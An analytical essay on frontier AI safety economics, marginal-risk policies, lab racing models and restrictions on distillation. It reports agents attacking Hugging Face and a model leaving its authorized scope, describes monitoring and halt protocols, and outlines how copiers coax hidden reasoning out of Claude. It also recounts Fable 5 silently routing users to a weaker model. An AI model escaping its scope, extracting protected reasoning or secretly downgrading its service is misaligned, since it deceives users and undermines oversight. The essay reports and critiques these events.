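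Safety costs would matter more in a market for cheap, interchangeable models. Suppose a leader and a follower both sell a model for $0.32 per million tokens. To keep its $500 million of fixed safety costs to 5% of the price, the leader would have to sell about 31 billion units a year, 31 times as many as in the example. It would probably either pay for its safety research with revenue from other products or stop competing in that market.

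### Whether safety pays for itself

Some people in the industry argue that safeguards cost nothing in the end, because businesses prefer to buy from careful developers, and careful developers have fewer accidents and lawsuits. If so, a follower that skips them loses money.

Anthropic markets itself on safety and has the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and safety clearly hasn't prevented it from growing at a rate few companies match. More than 11,900 customers each brought it at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 the year before. For every $100 that customers spent a year earlier, the same customers now spend about $900.

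But these figures don't show that safety caused the growth. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by 45% in the third. Thezvi attributes the slowdown largely to customers disliking several Claude models and being impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably changed much less over those three months, so customers seem to have been responding mainly to how well the models worked.

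Anthropic's prospectus describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear and warns that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and researchers. Lawyers write prospectuses cautiously, but a company that markets itself on safety would have good reason to mention evidence of a return if it had any.

The argument from accidents is stronger. Anthropic warns that it may have to withdraw, retrain or modify models already in use "at significant expense", as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that people could sue the company over harm its models cause. Safety spending pays for itself if

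Δp × L > F

where Δp is how much it reduces the yearly chance of a serious accident and L is what the accident would cost the company. If $500 million a year lowers the chance by one percentage point, it pays when an accident would cost more than $50 billion. That is about 5% of Anthropic's estimated value in May 2026, which was $965 billion, so a single bad accident could plausibly cost that much.

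A company can't lose more than it is worth, so for a follower worth $20 billion, a one-point reduction is worth at most $200 million a year. That would still cover the $50 million programme in the earlier example if victims and regulators could hold the follower responsible. If the follower publishes its weights from a country where foreign victims can't easily sue, L may be close to zero, in which case even a cheap safeguard wouldn't pay for itself.

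An accident at one developer also imposes costs on others, as Three Mile Island did on other nuclear operators. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about this, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also warned that other developers may not adopt similar safeguards. Anthropic's own safety spending can't protect it from those developers' accidents. So safety spending may be profitable for a large company that customers can sue, but it is least profitable for the developers most likely to skip it.

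### Speed and the customers leaders refuse

A follower that skips safeguards gains more from speed than from lower prices. It can release a model as soon as the model works, while a leader may spend weeks testing and fixing its own. When followers trail by three to seven months, even one month is a large part of the gap. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 by only two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, but customers could have used a competing model in the meantime.

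Safety research can also slow a lab down by taking computing power from capability research. Gan's economic model follows a lab for 18 months, from the point where AI automates coding until it outperforms the top human experts. The lab starts with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers, and research speed depends on the square root of the computing power used. Halving the share for capability research delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. By the same formula, moving 5 points from capability research to safety, which doubles the safety share, delays it by about 18 days. Gan assumed the shares and the square root, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't predict a real delay. If the lab takes the computing power from customers instead, research doesn't slow down, but the lab loses sales.

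Eighteen days is short compared with a lag of several months, so a moderate amount of safety research is unlikely to make a leader lose its position. Stopping work over a dangerous result could cause a longer delay, because nobody knows in advance how long the problem will take to fix. A leader also has the strongest reason to worry about a follower that doesn't stop during such a pause.

A follower doesn't need to be cheaper to win customers whom the leaders refuse. Someone who wants working attack code can't buy it from a well-guarded model, so the follower only needs a model that is good enough and doesn't refuse. GLM-5.3 apparently didn't refuse in Irregular's tests. Some of these customers have honest reasons, and a leader could win those back by verifying them. The whole group is probably a small market, since Anthropic's classifiers block only one request in 2,000, though they cover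 only some dangerous subjects. A follower therefore probably earns little extra from these customers by leaving out classifiers, even if a few of them use its model to do serious damage.

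## Whether unsafe followers weaken the leaders' own safeguards

Safety work costs a leader only a few cents of each dollar it earns, so a follower's lower prices give it little reason to cut back. The follower's missing safeguards might give it a better one. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, a leader may decide that refusing them achieves nothing. The argument runs like this:

1. Followers reach a leader's capabilities within months.
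2. Some of them release those capabilities without comparable safeguards.
3. People who want to misuse a model then go to the follower, so the leader's safeguards prevent less harm.
4. The safeguards still cost the leader computing power, customers and time.
5. The leader therefore relaxes them.

There is good evidence for the lag and the missing safeguards, at least for hacking with open-weight models. The third step is true but easy to exaggerate. Suppose a leader sells a model for twelve months, a follower matches it after five, and 80% of dangerous requests then go to the follower. The leader's safeguards keep their full value for five months and a fifth of it for the other seven, so they still prevent 53% of the harm they would have prevented without the follower. Leaders also replace their best models often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and was selling Fable 5.2 by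 the end of the year, so by the time a follower matches a model, the leader may have already replaced it.

The third step also applies only to misuse. Measures that stop a lab's own agents from attacking others, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, remain useful no matter how careless the followers are.

### What the companies' policies allow

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, added an exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would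 also have to keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk is hard to meet. In the earlier example, the leader blocks 99% of dangerous requests and the follower blocks 10%. The table shows how many of every 1,000 dangerous requests get an answer if the leader relaxes its safeguards to block 50%.

| Share of dangerous requests that go to the follower | Answered, leader blocks 99% | Answered, leader blocks 50% |
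|---|---|---|
| 20% | 188 | 580 |
| 50% | 455 | 700 |
| 90% | 811 | 860 |
| 99% | 891 | 896 |

Relaxing the safeguards makes little difference only when nearly everyone with bad intentions has already switched to the follower. Even then the leader would gain little, since classifiers like Anthropic's now add only about 1% to the computing needed to run a model. The promise to stay more protective than the follower is weaker, because a leader can keep it by blocking 11% when the follower blocks 10%.

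OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

Until Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, it was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to stopping training if it couldn't. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

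In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic claims that the world would be worse off if it fell behind. This differs from the reason in the five-step argument, which is that safeguards are useless because criminals can go elsewhere. Anyone who doubts that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes AI safer has no reason to accept its claim, and the company is not a neutral judge of the question.

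Anthropic's current promises to delay development depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match them, delaying for as long as that takes. If a close competitor lacks such measures, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider a pause in cases its promises don't cover.

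Careless followers affect the leaders' safeguards only if they are close behind. Anthropic does not say how many months make a lead "significant," and it could reasonably argue that a lead of three to seven months does or does not qualify.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Anthropic's revised policy dropped the pause commitment and turned some future measures into recommendations for the whole industry, but lowered none of the company's existing protections. One of the measures it now recommends is security strong enough to keep well-resourced attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic still promises to keep its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they were, whatever others do. Followers are therefore more likely to have weakened Anthropic's plans for more dangerous models than its current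 safeguards.

### Two labs that cite each other

OpenAI's exception and parts of Anthropic's policy rely on *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by other available models and tools. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

Marginal-risk reasoning can be circular, because each lab's estimate of the risk it would add by dropping its safeguards depends on what it expects other labs to do. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without a capable model's help and a 5% chance with it, and only two labs have capable models. If lab B drops its safeguards, lab A's safeguards no longer lower the attacker's chances, so A's marginal risk from dropping them too is zero. B can reason the same way about A. If both drop their safeguards, the attacker's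 chance of success rises by four percentage points, yet each lab calculates that it added no risk. But if A expects B to keep its safeguards, A's marginal risk from dropping its own is the full four points.

The word "unavoidably" could prevent this. Once a follower has published a model's weights, nobody can take them back, and a leader can fairly treat whatever that model can do as available to criminals. The risk from a rival's closed model is still avoidable because the rival could strengthen its safeguards, perhaps if asked. A planned release is also avoidable if the competitor might still cancel it. Even open weights justify relaxing safeguards only for capabilities the published model already has. By Zhipu's own account, GLM-5.3 was well behind Claude Mythos 5 at building exploits, so its release doesn't justify Anthropic releasing Mythos 5's hacking ability without protection.

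If Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must explain how its models and protections compare with competitors', how that affected the decision, and what it did to press for regulation. When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report, instead of only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. However, these are Anthropic's checks on itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that the company had given up hard barriers to releasing models and would rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

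### What a few months are worth

A leader's restraint can be useful even if followers are certain to catch up, as long as defenders use the extra time. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations instead of the public, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally good model.

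In AISI's tests, open-weight models had not matched Mythos Preview by July. If the lag in hacking stayed at the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured in October, a follower would match it in October or November. Defenders therefore had at least three months, and probably six or more, before a follower caught up.

How much that helps depends on how fast they work. If defenders repair a fraction d of the remaining flaws each month, the share left after a lead of L months is

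(1 − d)^L

| Flaws repaired each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% |
| 15% | 52% | 32% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% |

At a repair rate of 5% a month, most of the flaws are still there when the follower arrives, and three more months hardly help. At 15%, the same three months remove a further fifth of the original flaws. These rates are illustrative, and the real rate probably varies a great deal. A large software company can repair its own product within days, but a hospital with old equipment may never install the repair. Small organisations outside Project Glasswing benefit only if the project included the companies whose software they use.

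A restricted release may also lengthen the lead, because a follower can't collect answers from a model it has no access to.

### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI tightened its safeguards in the second half of 2026, although the argument predicts that leaders with close, careless followers will relax theirs. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let the work resume in stages under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that many projects involving OpenAI's Astra model remained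 paused until they met a tougher security standard.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power it uses to run the monitored models, far more than Anthropic's classifiers need. Detectors now examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are supposed to halt the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

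OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting both training and testing of its most capable models. In November, the company wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it did this "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

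These episodes are weaker evidence than they look, because nearly all of them concern OpenAI's own models escaping its control. OpenAI had just suffered a public embarrassment, and a second attack by its agents would have been its own fault whatever Zhipu or DeepSeek did. The company also mentions its competitive disadvantage while arguing for shared standards that would remove it. The argument that unsafe followers weaken leaders' safeguards should apply most strongly to safeguards against misuse, but there is less evidence about those. Anthropic did put stricter safeguards against hacking on Fable than on its earlier models in the same year that followers' models got better at hacking, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

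Short pauses also reduce a leader's lead over followers only slightly. A two-week pause equals about 15% of a three-month lead, or 7% of a seven-month lead. The more a follower depends on copying the leader, the less it gains from a pause, since it soon runs out of new answers to copy. The competitors that can overtake a leader while it pauses are mostly other leaders.

### Gan's model of competing labs

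The economist Li Gan modeled this competition between leaders in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). Three equal labs go through the same period as in Gan's single-lab model, up to AI that outperforms the top human experts. Each lab chooses only what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest.

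A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. The lab that arrives earlier is also more likely to win a commercial prize. Lab n's payoff is

Uₙ = e^(−H) × e^(−rTₙ) × (Πpₙ + B)

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens, where H is the total hazard that the labs build up. The second reduces the payoff for arriving late, at month Tₙ, by r = 0.25% a month. In the bracket, Π is the prize, pₙ is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth without it. The chance of winning is

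pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / Σₘ e^(−κTₘ)

With κ = 0.075, a lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds.

Delay lowers the hazard because safety researchers have longer to learn how to control each level of capability. Let V be the reduction in hazard if all N labs take one more month. A lab that delays alone gets only V/N of it. It also gives up r and some of its chance of winning the prize, which together are worth r + κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = 0.5 is the prize's share of everything at stake. So it slows down only while

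V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A rule that sets the same research share for every lab doesn't change their chances of winning, so the labs would keep slowing down while V is above r, which is 0.25%. Racing labs put half their computing into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the three labs together, they would put 0.06% into it and finish in 69 months, with a 6% probability of catastrophe.

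Gan then asks what happens if one lab restrains itself and the other two respond in their own interest.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share its rivals choose | Probability of catastrophe, one lab restrained | Probability of catastrophe, all three restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

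When one of the three labs restrains itself alone, it achieves between 27% and 30% of the benefit of a common rule. That is close to its one-third share of the hazard, and its rivals continue to produce theirs. The rivals slow down a little rather than speeding up. Gan finds, however, that they would speed up in response to a small restraint if the prize were smaller relative to what the labs are worth without it.

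By Gan's formulas, a restrained lab that spends 0.06% arrives after 69 months and its rivals after about 20, so its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. A voluntary promise to follow the common rule wouldn't last, since each lab would gain by breaking it.

The probabilities are judgements about a scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, then set κ so that this share was best for them. The model therefore can't show that real labs race because of the prize. If the starting probability is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a smaller but still large gain. If it is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose the 50% share. Surveys of AI researchers give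 medians of 5 to 10%.

A follower that copied well enough to compete for the prize could make the race worse by pushing the leaders to go faster. In the main version of Gan's model, two labs would each spend 11% of their computing on capability research, three would spend 50%, and four would reach the 95% limit. This result depends on the assumption that each added lab makes the others' models proportionally less dangerous. If each lab's hazard stays the same, the labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

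Gan finds, surprisingly, that labs would have no reason to race if each could free-ride completely on the others' capability research. In this ideal case, all three labs publish their capability findings immediately, so they advance together and each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize whatever it spends. If one lab does more research, the shared arrival date and the shared hazard each change by a third as much as they would if all three did more. Because both effects shrink by the same proportion, each lab faces the same trade-off between hazard and earlier arrival as the three would together, and it chooses the pace that the common rule would have set.

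Real followers don't produce this effect, because they learn of the leaders' advances late. With κ = 0.075, a three-month lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by 25%, and a seven-month lead improves them by 69%, so the leader still has a reason to race. Leaders and some followers also keep much of their research private, and each private result gives labs a reason to hurry. Gan models sharing between labs in one country and leaves out what foreign rivals would do with the published findings. The paper also treats the catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it doesn't count the harm that criminals could do with the labs' published capability research.

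## Restricting distillation: safety or commercial advantage

Leading labs try to stop followers from training on their models' answers, and the American government has threatened to punish companies that train this way. These restrictions may slow the spread of models without safeguards. They also protect the leaders' sales, so a lab that cares only about money would adopt many of the same rules.

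### What leaders do to stop copying

The simplest way to restrict distillation is by contract. Reuters reports that OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's restrict training a competing system without permission. Large partners can get permission. According to The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs*, Amazon has certain rights to distil Anthropic's models, and some of its engineers are using those rights to make smaller, cheaper versions for internal use. Apple has a similar arrangement with Google.

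Leaders also refuse to sell in some countries. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, citing national security. Chinese developers get around this by using proxy services that resell access to Western models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned such accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Anthropic has since tightened identity checks on the account types copiers used most.

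Hiding a model's reasoning is difficult because Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. The customer's software sends that reasoning back with each new request, in a form the customer isn't supposed to be able to read. A copier can alter other parts of the conversation to get Claude to write out the reasoning, or give the reasoning to an older model that is easier to trick. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes Anthropic's measures against both methods. Customers who opened programming accounts after August 31, 2026 can't change certain earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older Claude models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. Only the organisation that made a request can reuse the reasoning that Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for it.

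Anthropic also runs two classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and it looks for accounts with similar wording, payment methods and timing. It sometimes bans a network of accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. Since September 24 it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, so failed attempts can cost copiers money.

A developer that one lab blocks from distilling its models can distill another lab's instead. OpenAI has therefore suggested that the government help with sharing intelligence and developing best practices. Anthropic wants cloud companies that host models to cooperate too, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

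### What the 90 to 99% measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports "early evidence" that these measures cut copying by 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the claim more exactly, saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Nobody outside Anthropic has audited the figure. It covers only Anthropic's own platform, so it can't measure whether the copiers moved to another lab.

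A 90% cut leaves ten times as much as a 99% cut. Applied to the 151 million exchanges Anthropic counted by Alibaba, a 90% cut would leave about 15 million, close to the combined total for Moonshot and MiniMax that Lambert thought could meaningfully improve a model. A 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million, which would help much less. Exchanges are only a rough proxy for reasoning tokens, though, and copiers can still train on answers without the reasoning.

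The size of the fall also depends on the starting point. Hindustan Times reports that American labs moved to close an exploit, discovered in August, that had let Chinese companies read their models' reasoning. If Anthropic's "before" period includes the weeks when copiers were using the exploit, much of the fall may come from closing that one unusually large loophole. Anthropic admits that its measures may not stay effective.

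Anthropic says the classifiers' false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Even so, many of the requests they block could come from innocent customers. Suppose Claude receives a million requests, 1,000 of them from copiers, and the classifiers catch 900 of those. At an error rate of 0.1%, they also block 999 ordinary requests, more than half of everything they block. If copiers sent 10,000 of the million and the classifiers caught 9,000, about one blocked request in ten would be ordinary. Charging for blocked requests is much easier to defend in the second case.

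### What the measures cost Anthropic

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up 5 to 7% of its revenue as a result. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, la distillazione vale fino al 7% dei ricavi* cited people familiar with the company's talks with investors, who attributed 5 to 7% of revenue to distillation alone. The prospectus gives the same range, but for all customers that Anthropic found breaking its rules in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* explains that these violations also include reselling Claude without permission and using it in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, such as Russia.

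Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was $33.242 billion, so the customers it flagged paid it between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion. Distillers paid only part of that, and the amount is unknown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) says the estimate isn't a forecast that Anthropic will lose all this business.

Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of paid tokens. At Claude Opus 4.5's average list price of $10 per million tokens, several trillion would bring in tens of millions of dollars. That is well under 1% of revenue, though the count may cover only the weeks since the new measures began. Anthropic is short of computing power, so it can sell the freed capacity to other customers. The net cost of shutting out distillers is therefore probably far below 5% of revenue.

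### The safety case

Nobody can recall a published model, so the best time to intervene is before a follower has the capability. Guarding only the answers about weapons and hacking may not be enough, because general reasoning learned from harmless subjects can carry over to dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the abilities copiers most want, such as scientific reasoning and completing long programming tasks, also need strict safeguards.

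Slowing followers down also gives defenders more time. If Khan is right that the gap would almost double without distillation, a four-month lead would become nearly eight months.

Another argument for restricting distillation is military. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese army procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed one request made to its Kimi model on to Claude, and that the request was linked to the Chinese army and asked for analysis of surveillance footage. This is a reason to keep capabilities from a particular government, and it would apply however well DeepSeek's models refused harmful requests.

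The strength of the safety case for restricting distillation depends on how much training on a frontier model's harmless answers improves a follower model's dangerous skills and how much of followers' progress comes from copying, both of which are still uncertain.

### The commercial case

The same restrictions would suit a company with no interest in safety. Frontier labs spend billions on training and hope to recover the money from subscriptions and fees, which is difficult if a follower can copy the result and sell it for little more than the cost of running it. To protect that income, a lab would forbid competitors from training on its models' answers, hide the models' reasoning and ban suspicious accounts, whatever safeguards the copier had.

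Protecting investment is a respectable reason to restrict distillation. If copying removed most of the profit from training new models, companies would train fewer of them. But Arrow argued that keeping people from using what already exists is wasteful. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that if nobody could distil American models, two or three frontier labs would be protected at the expense of every other developer. Many of those developers are small American companies, and some may be as careful as the labs.

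The partners' deals also fit a commercial reading. The reported reason for Amazon's copying is to save money before its payments to Anthropic rise. If Anthropic requires safeguards on the distilled versions, nobody has reported it. (Copies for internal use are less of a misuse risk than published weights, which is a possible safety reason for treating Amazon differently from Moonshot.)

### Four ways to tell the motives apart

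A restriction can serve both purposes, and a company's stated reasons don't settle which one matters more. Its design is better evidence.

Distillation by a rival whose safeguards are as good as the leader's could reduce the leader's sales without making misuse any easier, so a rule aimed purely at safety would allow or license it. If the leader can't inspect the rival's safeguards itself, it could ask an outside auditor to do so.

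The subjects a rule covers also help show whether it serves safety or commercial advantage. Safety is a better explanation for a limit on help with viruses than for a limit on training a customer-service bot. This test is less decisive if general reasoning carries over to dangerous subjects, because there is then a safety reason to restrict nearly everything. A lab that relies on this claim should publish its evidence.

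Lost revenue is evidence of a safety motive only if the lab doesn't get the money back. When a lab turns away a biologist, it loses a customer, probably to a rival. Turning away a distiller also loses a customer but protects much larger sales later, so the lost fees show that the lab takes distillation seriously but are little evidence of whether its motive is safety or commercial advantage.

A lab interested in safety should want independent researchers to keep working, since they find problems that its own staff miss. A rule that blocks their work without good reason looks more like a way to keep knowledge inside the company than a safety measure.

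### The silent downgrade in Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The card disclosed that Fable 5 would send some users' requests related to advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers complained and that Anthropic changed course the next day. Anthropic now tells users when a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and API customers see a reason for each refusal.

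Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping the restriction itself. Its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI systems, a ban it described as standard in the industry. It also wants to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI, for example by optimising their own chips. It said most programming and machine-learning work was unaffected.

Anthropic said it made the safeguard invisible because a visible one would have taken longer to build. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way past it, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower. Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, and apologised. The explanation is plausible, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that Fable 5 already told users when it blocked requests about hacking,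 biology and chemistry, or distillation. So Anthropic was able to build visible safeguards for those subjects in time for the release.

The same post argues that developing frontier models can't be clearly separated from other AI research, including much safety research. A researcher studying how training makes models deceptive has to train models. Anthropic's classifiers have also tended to block harmless requests, so the restriction was likely to affect more requests than Anthropic intended. A researcher who didn't know about the downgrade might have published results from the wrong model.

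Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested a different rule. If the danger is that AI will speed up its own development, he wrote, the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else keeps access. Anthropic does the reverse, running some 30,000 Claude agents on its own research platform. It could reply that it watches those agents more closely than it can watch customers. Howard's proposal is hard to recommend on safety grounds, because it would give followers without safeguards the strongest tools. But it exposes a weakness in Anthropic's position, because a rule against accelerating AI does little to slow the frontier if it exempts the leading company.

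The table applies the four tests to this restriction, to the general ban on building competing models, and to the limits on hacking and biology.

| Test | Fable 5's limit on AI development | Ban on competing models | Limits on hacking and biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it spare a rival with equal safeguards? | No | No, unless the lab gives permission | Treats rivals like everyone else |
| What does it cover? | Frontier AI development, including work on adversaries' chips | All competing models | Dangerous subjects |
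| Does it cost the lab money it won't get back? | Probably little | Probably little | Yes, when legitimate customers leave |
| Does it spare independent researchers? | Not reliably | Depends on what counts as competing | Partly, through programmes for trusted users |

The limits on hacking and biology look like safety measures. They cover the subjects where misuse would do the most damage, and they lose Anthropic customers without weakening its competitors. A commercial side effect is that they make it harder for followers to copy those skills, as Zhipu found with Fable. Their main weakness is that they also affect outsiders who have good reasons to ask about these subjects.

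The ban on competing models looks commercial, and labs would probably impose it even if no model were dangerous. A lab could make the ban serve safety better by offering a licence to any developer that an independent auditor finds as careful as the lab itself.

Fable 5's limit on AI development falls between a safety measure and a commercial one. Refusing to help with an adversary's chips has a security purpose that doesn't depend on Anthropic's sales. Applying a broader limit to an American university or a careful competitor is much harder to explain without those sales. Anthropic's silence about the limit made it look worse, because customers who didn't know they were getting a weaker model couldn't object or take their work elsewhere.

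### Training data and lobbying

Critics also say that the leading labs have no standing to complain about distillation. Thousands of authors accused Anthropic of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. It has also faced a case over scraping Reddit (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 of distilling its models, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, called it "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

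Anthropic replies that distillation is a legitimate method and that the offence was using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. Just Security adds that authors can sue an American lab in American courts, and that the government has its own interest in keeping these capabilities from China's army, however the labs got their data. The argument about accounts is sound, but it condemns only lying to get access. A developer that signed up under its own name and then trained on the answers would have broken only a contract. Copiers also paid for much of what they took. Anthropic's revenue from rule-breaking customers over nine months was probably larger than its settlement with the authors, though only some of those customers were distillers.

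Critics accuse Anthropic of publicising distillation to lobby for government action against its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's progress. Anthropic urged Washington to act when it made its accusations in February, a month after the Trump administration relaxed its policy on selling some advanced chips to Chinese companies.

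Anthropic supported export controls before it published any counts of copied exchanges, and that consistency helps its defence. Evidence from other companies also supports its claims. In 2024, Microsoft's researchers noticed people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. The companies may be right despite their commercial interest, but Washington should check their evidence before using it to punish anyone.

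### What the law says about a model's answers

Reuters describes distillation as not illegal, and no body of American law clearly fits it. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, sorts the claims Anthropic could bring against a distiller into copyright, breach of contract, and torts and other statutory claims.

Contract law is the most direct way to restrict distillation, because the distiller agreed to terms when it opened an account. But a contract binds only its parties. If a Chinese lab buys transcripts from a proxy service, the proxy has broken Anthropic's terms, though the lab may never have agreed to them. Anthropic would also have to collect any damages in China.

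Copyright protects works of human authorship, so Claude's answers may not be protected, in which case copying them would not infringe copyright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works, and a lab might argue that its protections for hidden reasoning are such a measure. That argument probably has the same weakness, because the model also generated the reasoning.

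Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret. Just Security calls it a novel question whether answers systematically extracted from a model qualify. An answer that a lab sells to any customer is hardly secret. A model's hidden reasoning is a better candidate because leading labs take steps to conceal it, and each new protection probably strengthens their claim.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, may suit the large campaigns best, because their operators used false credentials to get past a ban. It would hardly apply to an ordinary customer who trains a model on answers he paid for. Fedasiuk would draw roughly the same line. American prosecutors could charge people in China but would have great difficulty bringing them to court.

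Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Congress in May 2025 that it should criminalise intentional distillation that violates a model's terms of service. Such a law would be simple, but it would let each company define the crime through its own terms, including bans on building competing models. A law against fraudulent access would stop the same distillation campaigns without giving companies that power. Members of Congress have since proposed House bill 8283 and its Senate counterparts.

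### Sanctions and China's position

The Trump administration has relied mainly on threats. In July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese models. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios then accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Fable while avoiding detection. Bessent wrote on July 23 that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" where covert, industrial-scale distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. On November 17 the Commerce Department answered Reuters' questions by referring to earlier statements, including Bessent's.

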